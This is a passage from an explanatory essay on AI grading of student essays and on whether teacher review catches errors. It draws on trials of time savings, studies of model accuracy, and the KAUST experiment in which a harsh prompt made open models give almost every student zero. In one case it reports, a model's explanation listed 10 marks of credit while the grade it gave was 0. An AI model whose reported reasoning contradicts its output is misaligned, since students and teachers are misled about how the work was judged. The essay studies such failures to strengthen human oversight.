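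A model can also be too harsh on everyone. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), Opus 5.5 graded 56 student projects an average of 41 points lower, out of 100, than the teaching assistants had, and GPT-6 Sol graded them 48 points lower. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the models worked from a slightly different rubric and without an execution report. A teacher who has graded even a few projects alone should notice a gap that large, but might miss a smaller one. Haiku 4.5 graded only 6 points lower on average, but its scores correlated with the teaching assistants' at 0.46, compared with 0.74 for Opus 5.5. A teacher who only checked whether the class average looked normal would prefer Haiku, although Opus ranked the students more like the teaching assistants did.

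### What happens when the AI improves

If the teacher corrects every wrong grade they detect and leaves the acceptable ones alone, a short formula gives the number of wrong grades that reach students:

errors left = essays × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose the teacher in the invented class catches half of the wrong grades. The school then switches to a better model that grades only 3% of essays wrongly. With wrong grades now rare, the teacher catches only a fifth of them.

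| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 3% |
| Wrong proposals among 120 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Errors corrected | 6 | 0.7 |
| Errors left | 6 | 2.9 |

Students are better off, with about three wrong grades instead of six, even though the review now corrects less than one error per class.

If a school's detection rate drops after it upgrades to a better grading model, its teachers haven't necessarily become less careful. Suppose the old model made twelve errors, four obvious and eight subtle, and the teacher caught all the obvious ones and two of the subtle ones. That is six of twelve, or 50%. If the new model makes only four errors, all subtle, an equally careful teacher will catch one of them, or 25%.

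These figures justify switching to the better model. With the old one, 5% of students ended up with a wrong grade after review. Any model that errs on fewer than 5% of essays would leave fewer students with a wrong grade, even if the teacher caught none of its errors. The risk that teachers will become complacent is therefore a poor argument against a more accurate system, unless the gain in accuracy is small.

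In the example, the better model prevented more than eight errors and the teacher corrected fewer than one. That result doesn't justify telling students that the review protects them. A university that promises a human check on every grade would be crediting the check with the software's accuracy, and the three students with wrong grades might have a harder time getting people to believe them.

A lower count also doesn't guarantee fairer grades. The formula gives a two-point error the same weight as a six-point one, and it leaves out the one-point style penalty because a one-point error is below the threshold. If the better model made fewer large errors but still took a point from every non-native writer, the table would show an improvement even though those students' grades were no fairer.

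The example also assumes that the error rate stays at 3%. A software update, an unusual assignment or a technical fault like the one in Massachusetts could push it back to 10% for one class. If the teacher still caught only a fifth of the errors, 9.6 wrong grades would reach students, compared with 6 when the old model made as many errors and the teacher was expecting them.

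## Whether teachers have time for a real review

A teacher who wants to find out that an essay graded 0 deserves a 6 has to open it, and opening 120 essays takes up time that AI grading was meant to free. This suggests an argument against relying on teacher review:

1. Schools and universities adopt AI grading to save time.
2. A real review requires the teacher to read the student's work.
3. Reading is a large part of the time that grading takes.
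4. So a real review saves little time, and a teacher who saves a lot of time is probably not doing one.

The premises hold up fairly well for long essays, but the conclusion is too strong. A teacher can read every essay and still save many hours, though fewer than some companies advertise.

### The arithmetic for 120 essays

Suppose a teacher takes ten minutes to grade an essay by hand. No More Marking's *How long does it take to assess one class’s essays* assumes the same average for marking with a rubric, within a range of 5 to 15 minutes. If reading takes four of the ten minutes, the invented class works out like this:

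| What the teacher does | Time per essay | Time for 120 essays | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades by hand | 10 minutes | 20 hours | – |
| Reads every essay but not the AI's comments | 4 minutes | 8 hours | 60% |
| Reads every essay and every AI comment | 4.5 minutes | 9 hours | 55% |
| Spends thirty seconds on each essay | 30 seconds | 1 hour | 95% |

The assumed four minutes per essay is tight. For a 1,500-word essay, the length in Copeland's example, the teacher would have to read 375 words a minute while judging the argument. Reading it in thirty seconds would require 3,000 words a minute. At 375 words a minute, the AI's 200-word comment alone takes about half a minute to read, so a teacher with one hour could read either the 120 comments or 15 of the essays.

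The saving comes entirely from the writing:

share saved = (time to write a comment − time to check the AI's comment) / total time by hand

Here the saving is (6 − 0.5) / 10, or 55%. A better model's comments might need almost no checking, but the saving could not exceed 60% as long as the teacher read every essay. Few teachers would call 11 or 12 hours "little time". By this arithmetic, a teacher cannot save 95% of the time and still give long essays a real review.

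### What the advertised savings assume

Companies advertise savings of that size. CoGrader's advertisement *Grade 100 Essays in 30 Minutes with Expert-Level Feedback* claims that its commercial tool (not the research system of the same name) cuts the time to grade 30 essays from four hours to 15 minutes, or 30 seconds per essay. At the rate in the title, each essay would get 18 seconds. GraderAI also advertises 30 seconds per essay, but with "No manual work", which leaves no time for review.

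EssayGrader (2025) does include the teacher's review in its estimate of time saved. The company estimates that grading an essay takes 20 to 30 minutes by hand, and with its tool one or two minutes for the AI plus about four for the teacher, a saving of over 80%. Four minutes may well be enough to read a school essay, so a teacher who used to take 25 minutes could save 80% and still review properly. But in an earlier post, the company estimated only 10 minutes for grading by hand (EssayGrader, 2024), and against that baseline a four-minute review saves 60%. The percentage saved therefore can't show on its own whether a review was thin. It is more useful to compare the minutes a teacher spent on each essay with the minutes it takes to read one.

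*Pensieve Grader* (2025) uses a formula to calculate that the software saves 40% to 80% of grading time on handwritten science and maths work. The formula includes the usual grading time for answers on which the software has low confidence and for the roughly 5% of its confident results that are wrong, but no time for confident results that are right. The time saved is therefore the share of answers that no instructor looks at. To save that much, instructors would have to find the wrong 5% without checking the other confident results.

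The best-known survey figure for the time AI saves teachers covers much more than grading. *The AI Dividend* (Walton Family Foundation, 2025) reports a Gallup poll of 2,232 American public-school teachers in spring 2025, in which the 32% who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. A blog post by the company Tutero, *How many hours do teachers work per week?*, puts total grading time at about five hours a week for American teachers and 4.6 hours on average across OECD countries. If both American figures are roughly right, most of the 5.9 hours must have come from other work, such as preparing lessons, unless AI had nearly eliminated grading.

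A teacher who spends five hours a week on grading would need four weeks to grade the 120 essays by hand and nearly two to read every essay and AI comment. American teachers already work more than 45 hours a week (Education Week, 2025), so they have little spare time for a review that takes longer than planned.

Teachers may also spend the saved time on more assignments. According to CoGrader's advertisement, teachers assign one or two essays a month without the tool and weekly writing with it. In the invented class, grading one essay a month takes 20 hours by hand. With the tool, four a month take about 36 hours if the teacher reads everything, or 4 hours at thirty seconds per essay. Students may well benefit from writing more often, but a teacher who moves from monthly to weekly essays and reviews them properly will spend more time on grading.

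### How grading time divides between reading and writing

The strongest objection to the argument is that teachers spend most of their grading time writing comments rather than reading. If so, AI could write the comments and leave teachers time to read.

The evidence on whether teachers have time for a real review is mixed. Kobeleva, in *Marking as a writing process*, surveyed 50 lecturers at the Open Polytechnic of New Zealand, well before language models could grade essays. The lecturers rated how long each stage of marking took, from 1 (short) to 5 (long). Reading and evaluating the work had the highest average, 3.72, followed by writing comments on the work itself (3.57) and on the marking sheet (2.93). Writing both kinds of comments probably took longer in total than reading and evaluating.

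Most of the lecturers combined reading and writing, though. The most common routine was to start commenting straight away while reading, and 90% decided what to comment on as they went. Writing comments may be part of how these lecturers judge an essay. If an AI writes the comments, the teacher has less to type but may also think less about the essay's quality.

Reading a student's work takes longer than writing a short comment on it. One teacher estimates in Tes that a good comment takes up to a minute to write and the student's work takes between one and five minutes to read.

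Lu and colleagues interviewed five experienced teaching assistants before building FeedbackWriter. One said that "the main time is writing those comments", but the assistants also found it especially slow to search each essay for the sentences relevant to each rubric item. The expert who later checked the AI's accuracy only had to mark rubric items as met or missing, and still needed about 13 minutes per essay. At that pace, the invented class would take 26 hours. Few rubrics are as detailed as this one, but the figure suggests that careful judging can be slow even when there are no comments to write.

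The objection is partly right. Writing takes long enough that AI drafts could save several hours, but the assistants in the FeedbackWriter trial saved no time. Some of those interviewed before the trial had feared that reading and evaluating the AI's suggestions would add to their work.

### The Princeton trial of AI-drafted comments

*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a Princeton team's randomised trial of giving graders ready-made comments. The trial covered four homework assignments in an advanced undergraduate machine learning course in autumn 2025, with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students.

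Comments were optional in this course, and students had rarely received any. The assistant first graded each answer alone and then clicked "Done Grading". For about half of the answers, chosen at random, a draft comment from the language model o4-mini then appeared, with no proposed grade. The assistant could send, edit or ignore the comment.

| | Without a draft | With a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that got a comment | 21.7% | 32.5% |
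| Average time in the comment stage, all answers | 3.8 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| Average time per character, answers with a comment | 0.27 seconds | 0.45 seconds |

The drafts raised the share of answers with a comment by 10.8 percentage points, but the comment stage took about 10.5 seconds longer per answer, or about 21 minutes for 120 answers. Time per character did not fall, and its apparent rise is not statistically significant.

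There are two reasons to think the drafts added less time than measured. First, on three of the four assignments, the comment stage took just under six seconds longer with a draft. On the fourth it took more than 24 seconds longer, but the times varied so much that a few very long ones may have produced the gap. Second, the timer started only when the assistant clicked "Done Grading". Comments written without a draft averaged about 115 characters and had a recorded time of 8 seconds, which is faster than most people can type. The assistants had probably written some of these comments while still grading, so the timer would have missed part of the work that a draft could save.

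Assistants without drafts left nearly four in five answers without a comment, so the drafts replaced little writing and mostly gave assistants something extra to read. Drafts might save time in a course that requires a comment on every answer. Here they led to more feedback, apparently without loss of quality. Students rated the comments as equally useful in both groups. Experts compared 105 matched pairs of comments and preferred the one from the draft group in 62% of pairs and the other in 4%.

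When a draft was available and the assistants sent a comment, they used the draft in 54% of cases, with or without edits. This share was 60% on the first assignment, rose to 78% on the second, and then fell to 43% and 34%. One assistant said it took longer to check that the issue raised in the draft was real. Another sometimes found it faster to grade without a draft because the drafts needed editing.

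Assistants also reported that, after seeing the draft, they would have given a lower grade on 3.9% of the answers that had one, or about 55 of 1,410. Mahinpei and colleagues did not test whether the lower grades would have been fairer, but several assistants described drafts that pointed out errors they had missed. One compared the draft to "an attention check" for times when they got lazy with long answers. The same assistant suggested letting the AI grade half of the questions automatically as an incentive for using the drafts, which would have left those answers without a human grader.

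### Work that a teacher can check quickly

Some student work takes less than four minutes to read. A teacher can compare a numerical answer with the answer key in seconds, so a real review of 120 such answers might take less than an hour. For chemistry exams, *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that instructors accept the AI's full marks and grade mainly the partly correct or ambiguous answers themselves. This is even quicker, but a wrong answer that the AI gave full marks would go unnoticed.

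Software can also speed up the review of an essay by highlighting the sentence behind each judgement. The teacher can read the highlighted sentence to decide whether it earns the credit the AI gave, but when the AI marks a rubric item as missing, there may be nothing to highlight, and the teacher has to read the whole essay to be sure. A hurried teacher who relies on highlights is therefore likely to catch undeserved credit more often than undeserved deductions. In Swanson's engineering classes, most of the tool's wrong deductions came from cropped screenshots or faint handwriting.

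No More Marking also reduces reading time, by showing a teacher two essays side by side and asking which is better. Each choice takes 20 to 30 seconds, and the company combines many of these choices into a score for each essay. The company says these scores are accurate to within 2 marks out of 40, compared with 5 for traditional marking, because the errors in quick choices cancel out. A class of 30 essays needs 300 comparisons. The company recommends leaving 270 to AI, so the teacher makes only 30, which takes about 15 minutes.

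That is thirty seconds of human attention per essay, the same as in the last row of the table for the invented class. This shows that quick judgements can produce good grades if there are enough of them. But in the version with AI, each essay gets two judgements from humans and eighteen from the AI. If the AI consistently misjudges an essay, two human judgements can't do much to correct the essay's score. The company gives teachers a list of the cases where humans and the AI disagreed, which would help, but checking those cases takes time beyond the 15 minutes.

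### What happens to checking under pressure

It is plausible that a heavy workload leads teachers to approve AI grades without properly checking them, but the evidence is indirect. No published experiment appears to have varied teachers' time or the number of essays they review and measured how many wrong AI grades they catch.

The closest example from grading comes from the Princeton trial. Towards the end of the term, one assistant who needed to finish the work stopped reading the drafts and concentrated on grading. This did not harm the grades, because the assistants graded every answer before seeing a draft. But when an AI proposes the grade, the easiest shortcut is to accept it without reading the essay.

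A lack of consequences may matter as much as a lack of time. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a March 2026 paper that found service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. Teachers' work is different, but a wrong grade can also go unnoticed, especially if it is too high.

A trial in Turkey suggests that some teachers may check AI output less than others. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports that researchers randomly gave some of 193 teachers an AI assistant, which they used mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. Average achievement didn't change overall, but it fell among students whose teachers had taught lower-scoring classes before the trial. The lead researcher, Alp Sungu, suspects that weaker teachers used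 the AI's material as it was while stronger ones revised it. The trial wasn't about grading, and his explanation is only a guess because the researchers did not observe lessons or examine the materials.

Many teachers work under pressure. Gallup's *Unclear and Unrealistic Expectations Threaten Teacher Retention and Wellbeing* (2026) describes a survey in which fewer than half of American public-school teachers considered the standard expectations for excellent teaching fully realistic. EssayGrader tells teachers that on days when they feel burnt out, they "can simply automate the entire process". Tired teachers are probably more likely to miss errors when they review grades, and those who follow this advice don't review them at all.

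An experiment on workload would not be difficult to design. Researchers could give similar teachers three hours to review either 30 or 120 essays, with the same share of wrong grades in both sets, and compare the detection rates. Existing studies have done only part of this. Lu and colleagues timed their assistants without measuring how many of the AI's errors the assistants caught. Dong and colleagues planted errors but didn't vary the time available.

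### Bulk approval and automatic return

A teacher can spend even less than thirty seconds on each essay if the software allows bulk approval, as Kira does with its single page for releasing a whole assignment. A teacher who has read all 120 essays may sensibly hold the grades back, compare them across the class and release them together. But a teacher can also use bulk approval without opening any of the essays, and so skip the eight or nine hours that a careful review would take in the invented class.

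Edutopia's *How AI Can Enhance the Grading Process* (2024) reports that CoGrader's co-founder, Gabriel Adamante, urges teachers to read the AI's comments carefully instead of quickly clicking "approve". Teachers can't read that carefully in the 18 seconds per essay that his company advertises.

Other tools can send the AI's output to students before a teacher has reviewed it. In the pilot described in *AI as a Teaching Partner*, teachers could give students instant access to AI feedback. The risk was fairly low because teachers still decided the final grades and used the AI mainly to help students improve their work.

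Swanson's tool also returned grades. He built it after coming back from two days of school trips in 2024 to about 450 ungraded assignments. In the past he would have marked them "credit" or "no credit", which is quick but leaves students' misunderstandings uncorrected. The tool could grade each assignment against his rubric and return it without another click from him, even if the student had handed it in late.

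He removed automatic return in April 2026, after the student thanked him for a comment he had never seen. A dashboard now shows him every proposed grade and comment, and he can edit, override, reject or return them in one pass. He thinks review "can't mean glancing at a score and clicking approve" and that the teacher has to check the work against the rubric. He says the new process is still fast but gives no times. Reviewing 450 assignments would take seven and a half hours at one minute each, or an hour and a quarter at ten seconds each. Ten seconds may be enough to check a photo of a finished model but not a page of code.

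Swanson's experience also suggests that saving time may not be a school's main reason for adopting AI grading. One of his administrators was less impressed by the time saved than by the fact that the tool requires a rubric, which everyday assignments rarely have. Teachers would realistically have just ticked those assignments for credit, so even a fairly quick review of an AI's proposed grades could give students more attention than they had before. A university that replaces ten minutes of a lecturer's reading with thirty seconds of approval can't make the same defense, because its students would get less attention.

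## Whether a teacher's correction makes the grade better

A teacher who finds the time to read 120 essays will disagree with some of the proposed grades, and changing those grades can make them better or worse. The University of Michigan's announcement of the FeedbackWriter trial results, *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026), treated the 12% of AI judgements that assistants corrected as a sign of how much human oversight matters. That follows only if the assistants' judgements were fairer than the ones they replaced, which a count of corrections can't show.

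### When corrections do more harm than good

Review improves on the AI alone only if teachers fix more wrong grades than they spoil acceptable ones:

wrong grades × share fixed > acceptable grades × share spoiled

Spoiling a grade here means moving an acceptable grade two or more points away from the fair grade. The condition follows from the definitions in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), a mathematical account of when a person and an AI together are right more often than either alone.

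In the invented class, a teacher who fixes 6 of the 12 wrong grades improves the grades overall only if they spoil fewer than 6 of the 108 acceptable ones, or one in 18. With the better model, which made only 3.6 errors per class, the teacher caught a fifth of the errors and would do net harm by spoiling more than about one acceptable grade in 160. That standard is hard to meet, because two competent people often disagree about an essay.

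This is the best argument against insisting on heavy review. Reading the essays does no harm, but a teacher who feels obliged to show some corrections, or who changes a grade over every small difference of opinion, can easily leave the class worse off. The argument depends on the AI grading better than the teacher, which it now does on some work.

### Models that grade more consistently than people

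*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI grading of a practical computer vision exam that 570 students took at KAUST, a Saudi university. Twenty human graders worked in ten fixed pairs, and both members of a pair graded each submission independently. Language models then graded the same work under 171 combinations of model and instructions. The best combination, Gemini 3 Flash with neutral instructions, was off by an average of 1.64 points out of 35. The two humans in a pair differed by 2.61.

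The comparison favors the model, because its 1.64 is the distance from the average of the two human grades. If a submission deserves 25 and the graders give it 23 and 27, they differ by four points, but their average is exactly right. If human errors are independent and similar in size, a third human grader would differ from the average by only about 2.3 points, and a perfect grader would still differ by 1.3.

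Habibullah and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a fairer test, which measures the model's distance from each grader separately and subtracts the distance between the graders. The model still did better than a human grader, by 0.54 points (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.71). Two setups of Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better than a human grader, GPT-5.5 was about level, and Claude Opus 5 did worse.

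As a rough estimate from these figures, a single human grader is off by about 1.8 points on average and the model by about 1.0, if the model's errors are also independent. A teacher no better than these graders who always replaced the model's grade with their own would nearly double the error. Averaging the two grades would leave the error at about 1.0. The error would be lowest with a weight of roughly 0.8 on the model's grade, so a strong pull towards that grade would mostly make the teacher's grading more accurate here.

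The estimate does not count mistakes that the graders and the model share. Habibullah and colleagues note the same limitation in their own test, writing that "better here means more reliable, not more correct".

Results from law exams are similar. In *GradeLegal* (2026), GPT-5 regraded 205 answers from four American law exams. Its scores correlated with the professors' at up to 0.93 with a detailed rubric and up to 0.80 without guidance. Human graders don't always agree closely with each other. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, cites a study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades agreed with the others' at only 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two studies used different exams, so these figures aren't directly comparable. A high correlation is also possible when one grader is consistently harsher than the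 other.

Eric Posner, a co-author of the GPT-5 study, attributes some of the inconsistency in human grading to fatigue and drift. He says in University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that "there isn't an objective grade," only a range of reasonable ones. If he is right, many overrides just replace one reasonable grade with another.

Results vary more for other kinds of work. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) found that, on 65 answers, good models agreed with human graders at least as well as two human experts agreed with each other. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), the models' average errors ranged from 2.7 to 5 points out of 27, and the models agreed less with human graders on older students' essays. A school therefore can't assume that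 a model that outperforms human graders on computer vision code will also grade history work better than its teachers do.

### How one instruction can ruin a good grader

The KAUST study also contains the best argument for keeping someone who can overrule the AI. Habibullah and colleagues added a short preamble that an instructor might plausibly write, telling the model to act as a harsh teaching assistant, award the minimum defensible score and "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly".

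With this preamble, 14 of 17 open models (which anyone can download and run) were off by more than 8 points out of 35 on average, and three of them gave almost every student zero. The two sentences about withholding credit caused the damage, and they had much the same effect when the preamble called the assistant "fair". The harsh tone did little harm. On this exam, the commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic became stricter but did not fail this badly, though GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43.

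In one case, both human graders gave a student the full 12 marks on a question and the model gave 0, although its explanation listed credit adding up to 10. Anyone who read the explanation would have seen that the grade was wrong. If a school discouraged overrides because its model usually grades better than its teachers, this kind of error would be harder to fix.

The effect of the preamble was also hard to predict. On a machine learning exam with 1,038 students, it improved seven of the 17 open models, because they had been too generous and the preamble made them harsher, which cancelled part of the error. Training small models on about 3,900 human-graded answers from the two exams nearly removed the problem, but an ordinary teacher who edits a prompt won't have done that.

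### Screening future teachers in Ghana

An experiment in Ghana tracked human overrides through to a real outcome. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, worked with a non-profit that recruits graduates to teach for two years in deprived rural schools. Applicants answer six essay questions, which evaluators grade from 1 to 5 against a rubric. A total of 18 earns an invitation to a day of interviews and exercises, where different assessors, who don't know the essay grades, decide who gets an offer.

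The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications to be graded by evaluators alone, by GPT-4 alone, or by evaluators with GPT-4's help. In the assisted group, the evaluator recorded a grade for each answer, then saw GPT-4's grade (half the time with its reasons), and then entered a final grade.

The evaluators did not simply rubber-stamp GPT-4's grades. When their first grade differed from GPT-4's, they overrode it 81% of the time, sometimes settling on a grade between the two. They overrode it 87% of the time when GPT-4 was more generous, but only 45% of the time when it was harsher. They had little reason to trust their own grades so much, since two evaluators grading the same answer agreed just 44% of the time, while GPT-4 repeated its own grade nearly 80% of the time.

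| | Evaluators alone | GPT-4 alone | Evaluators with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 194 | 175 | 328 |
| Passed the essay stage | 59.3% | 92.6% | 66.2% |
| Attended the interview day | 28.4% | 48.0% | 32.9% |
| Received an offer | 20.6% | 38.9% | 25.3% |
| Accepted (hired) | 14.9% | 26.3% | 16.5% |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, having GPT-4 grade the essays alone raised the hiring rate by 10.9 percentage points, or 73%. Giving evaluators GPT-4's grades raised it by 1.9 points, too small an increase to distinguish from chance. Evaluators also took 13–17% longer to grade with this assistance.

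GPT-4 succeeded partly because it passed nearly everyone. The organisation leaves places unfilled when it can't find enough good candidates, so any lenient screener would have produced more hires. Awuah and colleagues therefore compared only the top-ranked applicants from each group. Among roughly the top 50, about 32% of those ranked by evaluators working alone received an offer, compared with 49% of those ranked by GPT-4. GPT-4's grades evidently also contained better information about the candidates.

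In that comparison, however, GPT-4 alone was not significantly better than evaluators with GPT-4. So the experiment is good evidence that the AI outperformed unaided people, but weaker evidence that people made the AI's grades worse by overriding them.

Evaluators' growing scepticism of AI-written answers also caused overrides, although the grading criteria didn't tell them to be sceptical. Applicants had recently discovered ChatGPT, and a detection tool classed about 45% of the answers as AI-written. Evaluators overrode GPT-4 more often on these answers. GPT-4 alone led to far more offers than the assisted evaluators did among applications that were entirely AI-written, but the two methods did not differ significantly among the rest.

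The evaluators' suspicion apparently led the organisation to lose some good recruits. In a classroom it might be justified, because coursework is supposed to show what the student can do, and a polished essay by ChatGPT doesn't. The experiment has other limits as a guide to grading. It used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and it measured success at an interview day without following how well anyone taught. An essay on monetary policy has no second stage like the interview day.

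### When a person and an AI do better together

The pattern in Ghana is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

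Whether the teacher or the AI is the better grader matters. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights a split in the results of the same researchers' 2024 analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. This pattern suggests that review should help most with work the AI grades poorly and may do harm with work it grades well.

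A school can't apply this rule without knowing who is better at grading a particular assignment, and most schools have never checked. The averages also combine very different tasks whose results vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work between them, but warn that this is only an association.

Campagner and colleagues explain why the averages do not necessarily settle the question. A person and an AI together can outperform either alone if they make different mistakes and each catches the other's. In seven sets of clinical data, they found that a very strong AI can make people less willing to correct it, which they call the "dominance trap". They also found that the pair could still outperform either alone despite some automation bias if their errors differed enough.

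Teachers and AI make different mistakes. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, graded handwritten computer graphics exams before looking at the grades from an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.6. He then re-examined the disagreements and recorded decisions on 19 item grades, siding with the AI on eight, keeping his own grade on eight and choosing a new one on three. For example, the AI had given a mark for an answer the student had circled and then crossed out, while he had given zero to an answer that made the right point indirectly.

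AlGhamdi later judged that he and the AI had each avoided at least eight mistakes that the other made. This near tie means little, since he was the only judge, could see the AI's grades by then, and left most of the 116 differences of half a mark or more unchanged. The useful part is that he improved the grades by going back to the student's paper. In 11 of the 19 cases, he decided that his own first grade had been wrong.

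### Human grades as a benchmark

Defenders of teacher review can reply that agreement with human graders doesn't prove that an AI is accurate. If human graders and the AI both give confident prose higher marks than it deserves, their grades will agree closely but be wrong. Often, though, there is no better standard than human grades. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) notes that no public set of expert-graded calculus solutions exists, and that human graders disagree especially about borderline and unconventional answers.

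*Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the AI graded homework more harshly than people did. A question-by-question comparison showed that this was mostly because the human graders had missed real errors. This weakens the case for overrides, because a teacher who raised the AI's grades to match the human standard would have made them less accurate.

A total can also be correct when the marks for individual parts are wrong. On one physics olympiad exam, an AI picked out the same top five students as the examiners, but *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) warns that similar totals may hide different marks for individual parts. Such differences hardly matter for choosing a team, but they matter a good deal to a student who uses the marks to decide what to revise.

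### Errors that repeat across a class

A model can have a smaller average error than a teacher and still treat some students less fairly over a year. Suppose a teacher's grades are off by about 1.8 points in random directions, while an AI always takes one point from a certain student because of how the student writes. The AI is closer on a single assignment. Over nine assignments, though, the teacher's errors largely cancel and leave the student's average grade off by about 0.6 points, while the AI's errors leave it one point too low.

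Much of the error in AI grading does seem to run in one direction. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Opus 5.5's grades differed widely from the teaching assistants' grades, almost entirely because it graded more harshly. In AlGhamdi's exam, five of the seven AI grades he overruled involved the same mistake on two related questions. The AI gave students credit for using the right words, such as "smooth" and "rough", when they hadn't explained the idea.

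Teachers have consistent biases of their own and grade less consistently during long sessions, according to research cited in *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025). But a student usually has several teachers, whose biases partly offset one another. If a whole university uses one model, a student may lose points for the same reason in every course.

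A repeated error is at least easier to correct. A teacher who notices that the AI is rewarding vocabulary can rewrite the instructions and have that question regraded for everyone. This may do more good than dozens of separate overrides, which would help only the students whose papers the teacher happened to question.

### What the teacher knows about the student

Teachers also know things that aren't on the page. When a person has relevant information that a formula leaves out, researchers call it a "broken leg" case, after the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema even though he has just broken his leg. In such cases the person should overrule the formula, however accurate it usually is.

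The Greek teachers who mentioned illness and missed lessons were making a similar point. But the analogy works only if the extra fact is relevant to what the grade is supposed to measure. A broken leg changes whether the man will go to the cinema, but a student's illness explains a weak essay without making it stronger. Unless the institution wants grades to reflect hardship, the illness is a reason for an extension or a second attempt.

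Knowing the student can also make a grade less fair. *'They want You to Read Their Work'* (Doyle, Nash and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that a student's social or ethnic background can influence teachers' judgements. Many universities grade anonymously for this reason. Anonymity prevents this bias, but it also prevents most broken-leg corrections, in which a teacher changes a grade because of a relevant fact the AI didn't have.

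The argument is much stronger for comments than for grades. A special-school teacher in Doyle and colleagues' study said that negative marks on paper badly upset some pupils and that others dislike spoken feedback. A model given only the essay cannot adjust for this, but a teacher who knows the pupil can change the comment without changing the grade.

### What review is for besides accuracy

Even if no teacher could improve on an AI's grades, there would still be reasons to involve a teacher, and a quick approval would satisfy some of those reasons better than others.

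One reason for teacher review is that students should have someone who answers for the grade. Swanson noticed that his students readily tell him the AI got something wrong but would never say to his face that he had made a mistake. He thinks this is good for them, and his administrator wanted any contested grade regraded by hand. AlGhamdi gave his students a scan of their exam, the AI's report, at least five working days to review them, and an unconditional right to have him regrade the paper.

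A quick approval can satisfy much of this, as long as the teacher reads the work properly when a student objects. The student then has a named person to go to and gets a fresh human judgement, but only by asking for it. This fails students who don't realise that their grade is wrong or are too timid to complain. Swanson's experience suggests that an AI draft may make complaining a little easier, but this is one teacher's impression of his own classes.

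Students may also want a teacher to read what they wrote. Doyle and colleagues interviewed 12 teachers in England and held group discussions with nine students aged 13 to 17. One teacher said students want to impress their teachers and get them interested in who they are, and would stop investing in their work if they thought it was going through "an AI marker". A student said it was demotivating to know that "no one's ever going to check it".

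This is weak evidence about students in general, because these students were reacting to a description of a tool they had never used. They also saw advantages. One pointed out that a teacher with 30 pieces to mark in a couple of days might rush, and that AI feedback could be more thorough. Swanson's students, who do get AI-drafted grades, mostly care whether the feedback is fast and the grade is fair. In AlGhamdi's course, 60 students agreed to AI grading and 13 declined, but they were also deciding whether to join a research study, so some may have declined for reasons unrelated to AI grading.

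Students who want a teacher to read their work don't get that from a quick approval, which can also mislead them. If Swanson had approved the encouraging comment with a click, his student would still have been wrong to think a teacher had judged the work. But a teacher can read the work without regrading it. The teacher can read an essay with interest, add a sentence about the best paragraph, and leave the AI's grade unchanged.

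Teachers also learn something from reading students' work. Teachers in Doyle and colleagues' study said that it helps them get to know students and their quirks, and they worried about losing track of what a class had understood. One partly disagreed, and thought that teachers could spend the time on teaching if the software did the assessing. These are opinions, since the study didn't measure what teachers learn from grading. Still, AlGhamdi could use the discovery that several students knew the word "rough" without knowing what the values in a roughness map do.

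A teacher who approves grades quickly learns almost nothing about what a class has misunderstood, but may not need to read every essay to find out. If a fifth of the 120 students in the invented class share a misconception, 15 essays chosen at random will contain three examples of it on average, with a 97% chance of at least one. A new teacher probably needs more practice than reading 15 essays provides. Several teachers whom Doyle and colleagues interviewed feared that other teachers who relied on AI feedback would lose their professional judgement or never develop it. Without that judgement, a teacher would struggle to notice when a proposed grade is wrong.

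## Having the teacher judge first, and other changes to what the reviewer sees

A teacher who grades each essay before seeing the AI's proposal keeps practising their own judgement. The software only has to hold back its grade until the teacher has entered one. Schools can also make smaller changes, such as leaving the grade box empty or adding a confidence figure. Some of these changes help teachers catch wrong proposals, but others mainly make the proposals look more trustworthy.

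### Teacher-first order

In teacher-first order, the teacher reads the essay and records a grade, the software then reveals the AI's grade, and the teacher settles any difference. The AI's grade can't influence the teacher's first judgement, because the teacher hasn't seen it. The software also has to hide the AI's comment until the teacher has recorded a grade, since a comment like "a promising start with serious gaps" roughly reveals the AI's grade.

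Even when the teacher grades first, the AI's proposed grade can still influence the teacher when they reconcile the two. A teacher whose own grade was right may move halfway towards a wrong proposal.

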